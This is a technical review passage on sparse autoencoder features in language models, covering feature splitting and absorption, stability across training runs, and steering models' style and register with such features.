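A text-type feature can appear or disappear when the dictionary changes, even if the language model stays the same. A larger dictionary may have separate features for contracts and court opinions where a smaller one has a single feature for legal text. Two dictionaries of the same size, trained on the same text from different random starting weights, may share fewer than half of their features. A dictionary trained only on medical text probably won't have a feature for medical text in general, because that feature wouldn't distinguish any of its training text from the rest.

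### One legal feature in four dictionaries

Suppose a model marks legal text with a direction $L$ and uses three further directions, $K$, $S$ and $O$, for contracts, statutes and court opinions. All four have length 1 and are perpendicular. The activation on a contract is then $L + K$, and on a court opinion it is $L + O$. Several dictionaries could describe these activations:

| Features in the dictionary | Active on a contract | Active on a court opinion | Total strength on the opinion |
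|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Legal | Legal | 1 (and $O$ is lost) |
| Legal, contract, statute, opinion | Legal and contract | Legal and opinion | 2 |
| Legal, and opinion with $L$ built in | Legal | Opinion | 1.41 |
| Contract, statute and opinion, each with $L$ built in | Contract | Opinion | 1.41 |

A small dictionary may have room only for the broad feature in the first row. With more room, the penalty on total strength favours the last two rows, just as it can favour a single feature for "the" in mathematical prose. The opinion feature in those rows points along $(L + O)/\sqrt{2}$ and rebuilds the activation by itself. The penalty favours these rows even though the second row looks like the more natural result, because each of its features has a simple meaning and its legal feature is active on all legal text.

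The last row shows complete *feature splitting*, in which three narrower features replace the broad one and cover its texts. The third row shows *feature absorption*, which is harder to notice. The legal feature still exists, but it does not activate on court opinions because the opinion feature activates on them instead. A researcher who reads the passages that activate the legal feature most will find contracts and statutes, label it "legal text", and have no reason to suspect that it misses court opinions.

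Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the effect in *A is for Absorption* and showed how it arises in artificial data. They generated inputs from four known features and trained a dictionary with four features. When the known features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered them perfectly. They then made one feature, present in 5% of inputs, occur only together with another that was present in 25%. If we think of the common feature as legal text and the rare one as court opinions, the dictionary's legal feature was active on the 20% of inputs that were legal text but not court opinions, and inactive on the 5% that were court opinions. It was active only on legal text, but it missed a fifth of it.

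Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B with a property that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. One feature seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" was active instead, and its direction contained a small component for the letter S. Removing this feature badly damaged the model's ability to name the first letter of "short", but removing it no longer had much effect once the S component had been taken out of its direction. So the model was still using the information that "short" starts with S, even though the feature that seemed to detect such words was inactive.

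Absorption occurred in every dictionary Chanin and colleagues tested, and more often in those with more features or fewer active features per token. They counted only cases in which the main feature was completely inactive and a single other feature dominated, so the true rate is probably higher.

None of these tests involved text types, but text types meet the condition that causes absorption, which is that the specific case always implies the general one. For example, every court opinion is a legal text, and a feature for "wherein" in patents would be active only in patents. Absorption also reduces the number of activations, because a feature for a whole text type would otherwise activate very often.

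Chanin and colleagues detect feature splitting with the k-sparse probes that Gurnee and colleagues used on neurons. They count a split when allowing the probe one more feature raises its F1 by more than 0.03. Suppose legal tokens are 40% contracts, 40% court opinions and 20% statutes, and a dictionary has one perfect feature for each type. The best single feature has an F1 of 0.57 for legal text, two features reach 0.89, and all three reach 1. Judging the dictionary by its best single "legal" feature would therefore underestimate how well its features together identify legal text.

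### What larger dictionaries contain

Two of the published splits concern kinds of text. As Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) recount in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, the base64 feature that Bricken and colleagues found in a small dictionary splits into three features in a larger one, for letters, for digits and for base64 that encodes ordinary characters. A general feature for mathematical text also splits into features for particular kinds of mathematics. Neither split is much like dividing legal text into contracts, statutes and court opinions, because the base64 features for letters and digits depend on which characters a token contains, and the mathematical ones may follow topic.

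Templeton and colleagues trained much larger dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, but many of the extra features were dead, meaning they were inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features | Share that are dead | Features in use (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary is 32 times the size of the smallest but has only about 11 times as many features in use. Some of the new features are for subjects that have no feature in the smaller dictionaries, such as particular chemical elements.

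A text-type feature could be missing because training never got it started. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that dead features come partly from the geometry of the dictionary, and not only from a lack of variety in the training text. They built artificial dictionaries in which every direction mixes a part of its own, $u_j$, with a part $v$ that all of them share:

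$$d_j = \frac{\sqrt{1-\rho}\,u_j + \sqrt{\rho}\,v}{\lVert \sqrt{1-\rho}\,u_j + \sqrt{\rho}\,v \rVert}.$$

The larger $\rho$ is, the more alike the directions are. At $\rho = 0$, all the methods Chaudhry and colleagues tried worked reasonably well. At $\rho = 0.9$, more than 95% of the features died in TopK, a common design that keeps only the $k$ strongest features on each token. Split text-type features have the same structure, since the contract, statute and opinion features in the last row of the first table all contain $L$, which corresponds to $\rho = 0.5$. The problem is probably smaller in practice than the 95% suggests, because Chaudhry and colleagues left out the extra training terms that researchers normally use to revive dead features.

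Leask and colleagues tested whether a large enough dictionary would settle on one correct list of features, meaning a list that is unique, complete, and made up of features that don't break down any further. They trained eight dictionaries on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features. Across this range, the reconstruction error fell by more than half, while the average number of features active per token rose only from 35 to 44. The larger dictionaries therefore use about as many features per token as the smaller ones, but draw them from a much longer list.

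To see what the extra features were for, they added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, a method they call *stitching*. If the reconstruction improves, the feature contains information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the two dictionaries overlap, and the sum now counts the same information twice. A cosine similarity of about 0.7 to the nearest feature in the smaller dictionary separated the two cases fairly well in GPT-2. (In Gemma-2-2B the dividing line was about 0.4.)

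Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. Adding those 657 to the smallest dictionary lowered its error by almost 10%. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", where the smallest dictionary was noticeably worse at rebuilding the activations. So a small dictionary can simply lack a text-type feature, without having split or absorbed it.

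Other features in the larger dictionaries resembled *several* features in the smaller ones, which means they combined those features. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a larger dictionary may have one feature for "blue square" in place of separate ones for "blue" and "square".

Text type and topic could combine in the same way. If the text consists of court opinions, news reports and forum posts about crime, property and employment, a larger dictionary might have nine features, one for each combination, such as "court opinions about employment", and none for court opinions in general. Someone who tested these features one at a time would conclude that they all depend on topic, even if the model represents text type and topic separately.

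Leask and colleagues broke such combinations down by training a second, smaller sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. This *meta-SAE* describes each direction with about four of its 2,304 components. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, has components for scientists, famous people, Germany and words that begin with a capital E. When given descriptions of a feature's components, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The components were also similar to the features of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size.

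The components explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, but researchers could use the method to look for a lost legal feature. If the features for contracts, statutes and court opinions all share a component that features for news reports about the law lack, that component might be the broad legal signal.

No single dictionary size was best. When Leask and colleagues used single features to detect properties such as a review's sentiment or a text's language, the effect of dictionary size depended on the dataset. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing one to suit the task. A larger dictionary may even be worse for some purposes. When He and colleagues trained dictionaries on attention outputs in Qwen3-1.7B, those with 65,000 features preserved the model's predictions less consistently than those with 16,000. The researchers suggest splitting and absorption as possible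 reasons, but they didn't test this.

### Nested dictionaries

One way to keep broad features in a large dictionary is to stop the narrow ones from covering for them. Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, put small dictionaries inside larger ones. As Chaudhry and colleagues describe them, the smaller dictionaries have to learn general concepts without help from the larger ones. In its simplest form, training adds up the reconstruction errors for several sizes $m$, where $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ uses only the first $m$ features:

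$$\sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert^2.$$

In the court opinion example, where the activation is $L + O$, suppose the smallest group contains only the legal feature. If an opinion feature outside that group has absorbed $L$ and the legal feature is inactive, the group reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2. If the legal feature stays active, the error is 1. The full dictionary can reconstruct the activation exactly in both cases, so an ordinary loss is lower for the version with fewer active features. The nested loss also includes the smallest group's error, which pushes training toward keeping the legal feature active on court opinions and leaving only $O$ to the opinion feature.

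Temporal SAEs use a version of this with two groups. But nesting favours the features that most reduce the error across the training text, and these could be broad topics as easily as text types. It also doesn't protect features outside the smaller groups from being absorbed. If "legal text" is in the smallest group but "court opinions" is in the last one, features for particular kinds of court opinion could still absorb "court opinions".

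### Training again from a different random start

Training starts from random weights, and a different start can lead to different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. They then matched the features one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible, once using the encoder directions that detect each feature and once using the decoder directions that rebuild the activation. A feature counted as shared only if both matchings gave the same pair and both similarities were at least 0.7.

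The dictionaries shared 42% of their features, or 30% for a dictionary of 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B. Among nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of a dictionary's features had no match in any of the other eight. The overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training.

Three of Paulo and Belrose's example features have no real match in the other dictionary. A language model described all three as features for legal text.

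| Feature in one dictionary | Its partner in the other | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations | Single characters or short strings inside longer words | 0.10 |
| "The" and other common words in formal and legal language, such as licences and court documents | Punctuation and short words that join or separate clauses | 0.27 |
| Abbreviated places and institutions in legal citations | Punctuation marks | 0.44 |

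The legal descriptions predicted where each feature would be active with scores of 0.85 to 0.91, compared with an average of 0.72 for all features. The middle feature is close to a register feature. A researcher with only the other dictionary might have concluded that the model had no such feature. But Paulo and Belrose picked these examples because the description was good in one dictionary and poor in the other, so the examples don't show that legal features are less stable than others. Pairing features one-to-one can also hide cases where one feature has split into several, as it can when researchers match neurons.

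Leask and colleagues had found much better agreement, with 94% of features matched between GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size. Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference to Leask and colleagues' use of smaller dictionaries and an older design, which uses ReLU and a penalty on total strength. They also found this design more stable than TopK.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the stability of each feature separately. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7:

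$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{dictionaries with a match for feature } i}{95}.$$

The average was about 0.75, but few features were near it. Most recurred in nearly every dictionary, and a smaller group in almost none. The next table compares several designs with about the same number of active features per token. A feature "recurs" if it appears in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and "does not recur" if it appears in at most 5%.

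| Design | Recurs | Does not recur | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on strength | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% |
| TopK | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |
| TopK trained with several limits on active features at once | 71.6% | 2.8% | 87.6% |

The most stable design was also the least accurate. With more training, more of TopK's features recurred, but about 8% still did not after 10 billion tokens.

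Removing stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio meant to make up for how rarely the unstable ones are active. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%. Some of the stable features respond to constructions like "so as to" and "as described above", which a linguist might well count when describing formal prose. But Gerasimov and colleagues print no example of a feature for a whole genre or register.

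An unstable feature can still reflect something real in the model. Suppose legal texts vary in two independent ways, so that their activations fill a plane. One dictionary might cover the plane with three features at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with three at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can rebuild every point in the plane, but the closest features in the two sets are 60° apart, a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so none of them match.

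Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. The unstable features of one dictionary lay mostly in a limited set of dimensions, and those dimensions fitted the unstable features of other dictionaries almost as well. The team also produced the effect artificially by placing 20 of 100 known features in a single plane. Those 20 recurred in only about a quarter of the runs, while the other 80 recurred in almost all of them. The team cautions that this doesn't prove every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

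Stability is also a useful check on feature descriptions. In dictionaries trained on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, few features recurred across runs, although many still got descriptions that scored well. A convincing label like "court documents" is therefore weak evidence until the feature turns up in a second run. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, kept the most reproducible ones and briefly trained the resulting dictionary, which rebuilt the activations almost as accurately as the original.

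### Training on medical text only

The features depend on the training text as well as the dictionary's size. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained dictionaries on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B using only medical questions and answers, about 50 million tokens in all. They argue that a dictionary trained on general text uses most of its features for common patterns and has few left for specialist ones. Their dictionaries explained about 15–20% more of the variance than public dictionaries trained on general text, and had features for concepts as specific as infectious mononucleosis. The comparison presumably used medical text, which would favour dictionaries trained on such text.

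A dictionary trained only on medical text gains almost nothing from a feature that separates medical text from everything else. Suppose the model marks medical text with a direction $m$ at strength 2, and other text has none of it. The dictionary adds a constant vector, the decoder's bias, to every reconstruction. If all the training text is medical, this constant can include $2m$, which reconstructs the medical part of every activation without any active feature. A medical feature would then add to the sparsity penalty on every token without improving the reconstruction.

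More generally, suppose a share $p$ of the tokens are medical and the direction has strength $c$ on them. The best constant is $pc$, which leaves an average squared error of $p(1-p)c^2$. A medical feature would remove this error but would have to be active on a share $p$ of the tokens, so it would reduce the squared error by $(1-p)c^2$ per activation. The values here are for $c = 2$.

| Share of medical tokens | Average error without the feature | Error saved per activation |
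|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.12 | 3.88 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 97% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

A dictionary benefits from a medical feature when medical text is rare in its training data, but if 97% of that data is medical, a feature for the other 3% would be more useful. So if a dictionary trained on mostly medical text lacks a medical feature, the cause is how the dictionary was built, and the model may still represent medical text just as clearly.

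The same reasoning applies to layout. O'Neill and colleagues put their examples into one format so that the dictionary wouldn't need many features for the structure of the text. This suits a study of medical concepts, but it removes much of what a study of genre would look for. About 94% of the examples also come from one collection of entrance-exam questions. The dictionary could still learn to separate a question from its answer options, because that difference occurs within an example. To find features for registers within medicine, researchers would need to train it on a mixture of texts, such as case reports, patient leaflets, research abstracts and forum posts.

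### What a missing or unstable feature shows about the model

A model may have information about something even if the dictionary has no feature for it. O'Neill and colleagues recall that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but that Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary, which had 34 million features.

An absent "patent" feature is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't distinguish patents. A probe on the original activations is a better test because it doesn't depend on the dictionary. If the probe separates patents from engineering articles about the same inventions, the activations contain the information, and the dictionary has split it across several features, absorbed it into others or left it out. Testing several features together would help distinguish these cases. If carefully trained probes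 fail at every layer, that is evidence that the model doesn't represent the difference, at least in a form that simple probes can detect.

Training several dictionaries helps show whether a feature is missing from one by chance. If a patent feature would normally turn up in 75% of runs, any one dictionary has a 25% chance of lacking it, but three independent ones have only about a 1.6% chance of all lacking it. Three dictionaries trained on educational web pages could still all lack it because those pages contain few patents, so at least one dictionary should be trained on text that includes many.

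An unstable feature may respond reliably to patents, and removing it may change the model's predictions, but another run could have divided the same information differently. The result of removing it therefore applies only to that one direction, and a claim about how the model handles patents would need similar results from features in other dictionaries. A feature that recurs in every run is a better candidate for something the model distinguishes. But all 96 runs share a training method and a body of text, so if court opinions absorb the legal feature in one run, they may well do so in all of them.

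## Do the features change the style and format a model predicts?

Some features change how a model writes. Adding slang features to a chat model's activations changes the formality of its output, even in languages that researchers didn't use to find the features. For German, researchers have traced how one neuron in a small model affects the words the model predicts. There is much less evidence for genres such as legal prose or patents. In the few available comparisons, prompting controls the output better than intervening inside the model.

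Researchers can test a feature by removing it (ablation), adding it (steering), or calculating its direct effect on the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. The results can differ. Removing a feature may not change the output because other features carry the same information, while adding it may change the output greatly because the researcher pushes it far beyond its usual strength.

### The direct effect on the output scores

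At the end of a transformer, the model compares the residual stream with one vector for each token in its vocabulary. The more closely the stream points along a token's vector, the higher that token's score. A feature adds its own direction to the stream, so its direct effect on the score of token $t$ is

$$\Delta_t = f\,(d \cdot u_t),$$

where $f$ is the feature's strength, $d$ its direction and $u_t$ the token's vector. Calculating this for every token is called *projection onto the vocabulary*. It needs only the model's weights and the dictionary, not any text.

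Suppose a legal feature has a strength of 5, and $d \cdot u_t$ is 0.3 for "shall" and −0.1 for "gonna". The feature raises the score of "shall" by 1.5 and lowers that of "gonna" by 0.5. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the odds between the two words change by a factor of

$$\frac{e^{1.5}}{e^{-0.5}} = e^{2} \approx 7.4.$$

If "gonna" was 10 times as likely as "shall" before, it is now about 1.4 times as likely. A feature that raised every token's score by 1.5 would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

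The calculation is less exact in a real model, because the model rescales the residual stream just before computing the scores, and the rescaling depends on everything else in the stream. The projection therefore shows which tokens a feature favours more reliably than how much it favours them.

It also leaves out the feature's effects through later layers. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for "the" in mathematical prose in a one-layer model, where features can affect the output only directly. In a model with dozens of layers, the direct effect may be a small part of the total.

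### Features with a clear direct effect

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used this projection to test whether the tokens each feature favours most belong together, covering whole dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. A feature passed if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar vectors in the model, and if its effect was concentrated on few tokens. One feature that passed in Gemma-2-9B favours "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and related words. Another favours "your" in several languages.

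On average, 24% of the features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% of those in Gemma-2-9B passed, with more near the first and last layers than in the middle. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost none passed in the early layers, but more than half did in the last. The percentages depend on the cut-offs, which Liu and Deng set so that half the features in one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, would pass each test. The pattern by depth was much the same with other cut-offs.

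The two Gemma models use the same vectors to read tokens and to predict them, so an early feature that recognises the word "ice" can look like one that predicts it. Llama uses separate vectors. When Liu and Deng projected the encoder's weights onto Llama's input vectors, many early features matched particular input tokens, and this declined with depth.

They then checked the projections by setting features to zero. For 100 passing features in each tested layer, they took the text that activated the feature most and measured how much the score of the feature's top token changed. For comparison, they zeroed a feature that had failed the test but was active at the same position and had a direction of about the same length. Zeroing the passing feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for passing features and 0.02 to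 0.13 for the others. A change of 0.8 multiplies or divides a token's odds against an unaffected token by about 2.2. The effects are probably smaller in ordinary text, since these were measured at each feature's strongest activation.

A text-type feature might well fail this test even if it matters for prediction. Words such as "shall", "plaintiff" and "hereinafter" have little spelling in common, and a feature for legal prose might make hundreds of them slightly more likely instead of making a few much more likely. Liu and Deng call features that fail "non-semantic", but the term refers only to the tokens that the features make more likely.

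Some of these features affect the output indirectly by changing where the next layer attends. Liu and Deng used the weights to predict which features focus attention on a few targets, then removed those features. The median effect on attention was at least 43 times that of removing a comparable feature. A legal feature could, for example, direct attention to where a contract defines a term, but Liu and Deng didn't sort the features by text type.

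The signs that attention was involved were strongest in the middle layers, where the fewest Gemma features passed the token test. Gurnee and colleagues also found their context neurons mostly in the middle layers. This fits the idea that text-type signals often act indirectly, although it doesn't show that any particular signal does.

### Why a text type might act through later neurons

Boosting certain words by a fixed amount is a crude way to use the text type. In a contract, "shall" is likely after "the tenant" but not after "of". A legal feature that acted only on the output scores would raise the score of "shall" by the same amount in both places.

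A neuron in a later layer can combine the text type with the preceding words. Let $p$ be 1 after a phrase such as "the tenant" and 0 elsewhere, and let $g$ be 1 in legal text and 0 elsewhere. A neuron that computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(p + g - 1)$$

has an activation of 1 after "the tenant" in a contract and 0 in every other case. If this neuron raises the score of "shall", the legal feature affects the prediction even when its own direction has nothing to do with the word. Projection onto the vocabulary would miss the effect, but removing the legal feature would reveal it.

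### A neuron for German and the phrases that depend on it

In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) found a circuit of this kind in Pythia-70M. It begins with a neuron in layer 3 that is active on German text. Neurons in later layers continue common German *n-grams* (short runs of tokens), but only when the German neuron is active.

To find the neuron, Quirke and colleagues collected 10,000 activations of every neuron on German text and 10,000 on English text. Both sets of text came from the European Parliament proceedings in The Pile, so their topic and register were much the same. A probe that used only neuron 669 in layer 3 distinguished the two languages with an F1 of 0.97.

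They removed the neuron's signal by fixing its activation at its average on English text instead of at zero, so the later layers still received a normal value, but one typical of English. This raised the loss on German text by more than 10%. Gurnee and colleagues had found a similar result for French in the same model.

Quirke and colleagues then separated the neuron's direct effect on the output from its effect through later layers.

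1. To measure the direct effect, they ran the model normally and stored the outputs of all the later layers. They ran it again with the neuron fixed, but put the stored outputs back in place. Only the neuron's own contribution to the final scores could then differ.
2. To measure the indirect effect, they ran the model with the neuron fixed and stored the later layers' outputs. They then ran it with the neuron working normally, but with the stored outputs in place. The neuron's direct contribution was intact, while the later layers behaved as if the text were not German.

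Both effects contributed to the increase in loss on German text. The direct effect looked like the fixed boost described above. The researchers collected 188 tokens common in German but not English, and 188 common in English but not German. The neuron strongly raised the scores of the German tokens and barely changed the scores of the English ones.

To study the indirect effect, they searched for three-token sequences (trigrams) that the model predicts well with the neuron but much worse without it, mainly because of the later layers. They tested each candidate after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most common German ones. This removed the meaning of the original passage, so the model could use only the trigram and the fact that the surrounding tokens were German.

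Fixing the neuron more than doubled the fully trained model's loss on the 189 selected trigrams. Doubling the loss on a token squares its probability, so a probability of 0.6 would fall to 0.36. Most of the increase in loss came through the later layers.

Quirke and colleagues chose these trigrams because they depend on the neuron, so the result shows that the circuit exists but not how many German phrases use it. The neuron may also belong to other circuits. The later part of this circuit is hard to isolate because no single neuron corresponds to the response to a given phrase.

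### How the circuit formed during training

The developers of Pythia saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, throughout training. Quirke and colleagues used them to see when each part of the circuit appeared.

| Checkpoint | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 10 | The model learned nearly all the trigrams at once, and many German neurons appeared |
| 10 to 15 | Most of the new German neurons stopped distinguishing German from English |
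| 13 | Neuron 669 reached an F1 of 0.9 |
| 20 | Fixing neuron 669 raised the loss on German text by only 0.4% |
| 30 | Its F1 reached 0.97, while the trigrams had so far hardly depended on it |
| 100 | Fixing it raised the loss on German text by more than 10% |

The model thus learned separately to recognise German and to continue German phrases, and only later and gradually connected the two abilities. Quirke and colleagues call this a *second-order circuit* because it consists of parts that already existed. They had expected a sudden change, as earlier work had suggested for other abilities. Many things changed suddenly around checkpoint 10, but they suspect this is partly because Pythia's training gradually increases the learning rate (the size of each update) at the start.

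The early German neurons also show that a neuron with a good probe score may have little effect on the model's predictions. At some point in training, 229 neurons reached an F1 above 0.85, yet fixing the activations of most of them had no noticeable effect on the loss.

It's unclear why the model connects the parts, since its predictions of the trigrams hardly improved afterwards. Quirke and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the connection reduces interference. If the model stores many phrases in the same neurons, an English phrase could partly activate the response to a German one, and requiring the German neuron to be active would prevent this. The benefit would then appear mainly on text that isn't German, which the loss on German trigrams doesn't measure.

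This circuit concerns language, not genre. Almost every word of a German text identifies the language, and most German phrases never occur in English, so a model that relies strictly on the German neuron does little harm to its predictions. Registers mostly share their words and phrases, so a model that blocked "null and void" outside contracts would predict badly when a news report used the phrase about an election. If similar circuits exist for registers, they may make a phrase more or less likely rather than switch it on and off.

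### Steering with features that detect machine-written text

Steering can change the form of the output entirely. When Templeton and colleagues steered with a code-error feature, the model produced an error message. Steering can also change the output in ways that the feature's label doesn't suggest.

Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied features of Gemma-2-2B that help tell machine-written text from human writing. Their main dataset contains human texts and the output of many models, from older ones such as OPT to GPT-4o, in areas such as finance, medicine, Reddit posts and arXiv papers. They added up each feature's strength over a text and tested how well a threshold on that sum separated human from machine-written texts. They focused on layer 16, where the features worked best on new data.

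Some features detected machine-written text in many domains, and others mainly in one. A "domain-specific" feature detects machine-written text within a domain, not the domain itself, so a "finance" feature might be inactive on most human writing about finance.

The general features were good at detecting recent models' text in finance, medicine and encyclopedia-style writing. They did worse on arXiv papers and worst on student essays and restaurant reviews. Kuznetsov and colleagues conclude that recent models have a recognisable default style, with long introductions and repeated points, but can avoid it when a prompt asks for something more personal.

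To steer the model, they added a feature's direction at every token, scaled to $\lambda$ times the feature's highest strength in a reference dataset, with $\lambda$ between −4 and 4. GPT-4o then described how the output changed. The table compares its descriptions with the texts that activate each feature most and with sample outputs at $\lambda = 4$.

| Feature, with its domain | Most active on | GPT-4o's description of strong steering | In a sample output |
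|---|---|---|---|
| 6513, finance | Informal, opinionated speech | Unnecessary background | Neil Armstrong is a "cool guy" |
| 14953, medicine | Advice addressed to "you" | Dense, academic phrasing | A sentence about the Moon landing becomes advice to contact a local office |
| 1416, wikiHow | Documents with missing formulas | Philosophical or speculative passages | A Catholic priest is the first person to die on the Moon |
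| 4773, Wikipedia | Several forms of the same word | Invented details | The peoples of North America and Europe have been in contact for centuries |

The first two features seem closest to register. For both, the sample output fits the texts that activate the feature better than it fits GPT-4o's description. The finance feature made a factual sentence chatty and enthusiastic. The medicine feature produced second-person advice, and Kuznetsov and colleagues note that it turned every answer into legal advice. GPT-4o's description would have led a reader to mistake the medicine feature for a formality feature.

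Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that the earlier study did not evaluate the accuracy of its feature descriptions. For their detector, they had a language model use each description to predict how strongly the feature would respond to a set of documents. They could then discard features whose descriptions led to poor predictions. This tests whether a description captures what activates a feature, so a description could pass and still be wrong about the effect of adding the feature.

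Factual errors also appeared when the researchers subtracted features. With the medicine feature at $\lambda = -4$, the model produced a text in which the first person on the Moon was a woman. The examples compare −4 with 4, not with unsteered output, so it's hard to tell how many errors the steering caused and how many a model of this size would have made anyway.

Steering strength is another problem. If a feature's maximum activation is 50 and it is usually about 10 when active, steering with $\lambda = 4$ adds $4 \times 50 = 200$ at every token, or 20 times the usual amount. In ordinary text, the feature would be active on only a few tokens. Such a test can show what the model does under extreme conditions, but not what the feature contributes to normal predictions.

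Formatting may also explain some of the detection results. GPT-4o put double line breaks in almost all its texts, and some of the human texts had stray spaces before commas. Feature 8689, one of the best at detecting GPT models, is also sensitive to ellipses with too many dots. Kuznetsov and colleagues checked for such problems and found that most of the important features were not among the most affected.

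### Steering slang across languages

*A Universal Vibe?* (Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein, 2026) reports the most direct experiment on register. It looked for features of informal language in Gemma-2-9B-IT, a chat model, using words that have both a standard and a slang meaning. In English, for example, "fire" can mean flames or something excellent. The dataset has 2,835 labelled examples in English, 4,527 in Hebrew and 1,259 in Russian. Because the same words appear in both the standard and the slang examples, a feature can't separate the two just by responding to words that occur only in slang.

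They recorded the features active on the word itself, at layers 9 and 20, and ranked them by

$$\Delta_i = P(\text{active} \mid \text{slang}) - P(\text{active} \mid \text{literal}).$$

A feature that is active on 40% of the slang uses and 10% of the literal ones scores 0.3. For each language, Kialy and colleagues kept the 100 highest-scoring features out of 131,072.

At layer 20, 10 features were in the top 100 for all three languages, 30 for two and 210 for only one. Most of the signal was therefore specific to one language, but the overlap was far larger than chance would produce. When the researchers shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the average overlap was 0.74 features and the highest was 7.

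No single feature identified slang well. When one feature at layer 20 was active, the usage was slang 97% of the time, but the feature was active on only 24% of the slang. Another was active on more than 85% of the slang, but often on literal uses too. This fits the idea of register as a combination of many weak cues.

Steering with the shared features changed how formal the model's output was in English, Hebrew and Russian. It also worked in six languages that were not used to find the features, including Japanese, Thai, Amharic and Georgian. Features that merely raised the scores of English slang words would be unlikely to do this, so the result is good evidence that the model has a signal for informality that is partly independent of vocabulary and language.

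The dataset controls for the target word but not for its meaning or the words around it. "Fire" and "sick" are both praise in their slang senses, so a feature for enthusiastic approval could also rank highly. The slang examples probably also contain other informal words, which the model can detect through attention. Steering changed formality and not just the use of the target words, which partly addresses this objection. But praise and informality often occur together, so comparing informal complaints with formal praise would be a useful further test.

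### Formality and literary style

A model's usual level of formality limits what steering can show. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) studies formality in diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several steps instead of predicting the next one. Before steering, about 55–58% of the text from two of these models was formal, compared with about 73–78% for two others. The paper therefore tracks formality features in the first pair and informality features in the second. If 78% of a model's output is already formal, steering can raise that figure by at most 22 points, so a small increase wouldn't necessarily mean that the feature is weak.

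They also projected the features onto the vocabulary and found that the favoured tokens formed coherent groups. The projection works because these models, too, turn internal activations into token scores. However, the results may not hold for models that write from left to right.

Evidence about literary style is more anecdotal. In an example from *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), Gemma 2 9B-IT wrote the same restaurant scene with and without steering on a style feature. The unsteered version opens with candlelight and compares the pasta sauce to a pool of blood. The steered version opens with the sound of cutlery, escaping steam and quiet conversation, then moves to short physical actions and dialogue.

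The study highlights three qualities of the steered version: its sounds, its focus on bodies and objects, and its lack of words that name emotions. But the printed opening of the ordinary version doesn't name any emotions either, so the clearest difference is the change from sights to sounds. Two samples from the same model can easily differ this much without steering. Attributing the difference to the feature would require many pairs of scenes, scored by readers who don't know which scenes were steered.

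### Comparison with prompting

A user who wants formal prose can ask for it, so prompting is the natural baseline for steering. AxBench (Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on many concepts by testing whether a model works a given concept, such as baseball, into its answers. In the original results, steering with sparse autoencoders did poorly.

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) traces much of that result to the feature labels. It uses labelled datasets to decide which feature represents a concept, instead of asking a language model to describe each feature. With these labels, the same kind of dictionary steers far better than Wu and colleagues reported, though still not quite as well as prompting. This method should suit text types, because corpora such as The Pile and CORE already have labels. However, AxBench's baseball example is a topic, and register might be easier or harder to steer.

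Another approach changes the model's output scores directly instead of its activations. *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection* (2026) adds a bonus for words that would be likely in a chosen author's writing, given the few words before them. When the bonus was large, the text sometimes got stuck in meaningless repetition, probably because the bonus favoured tokens the model would normally avoid.

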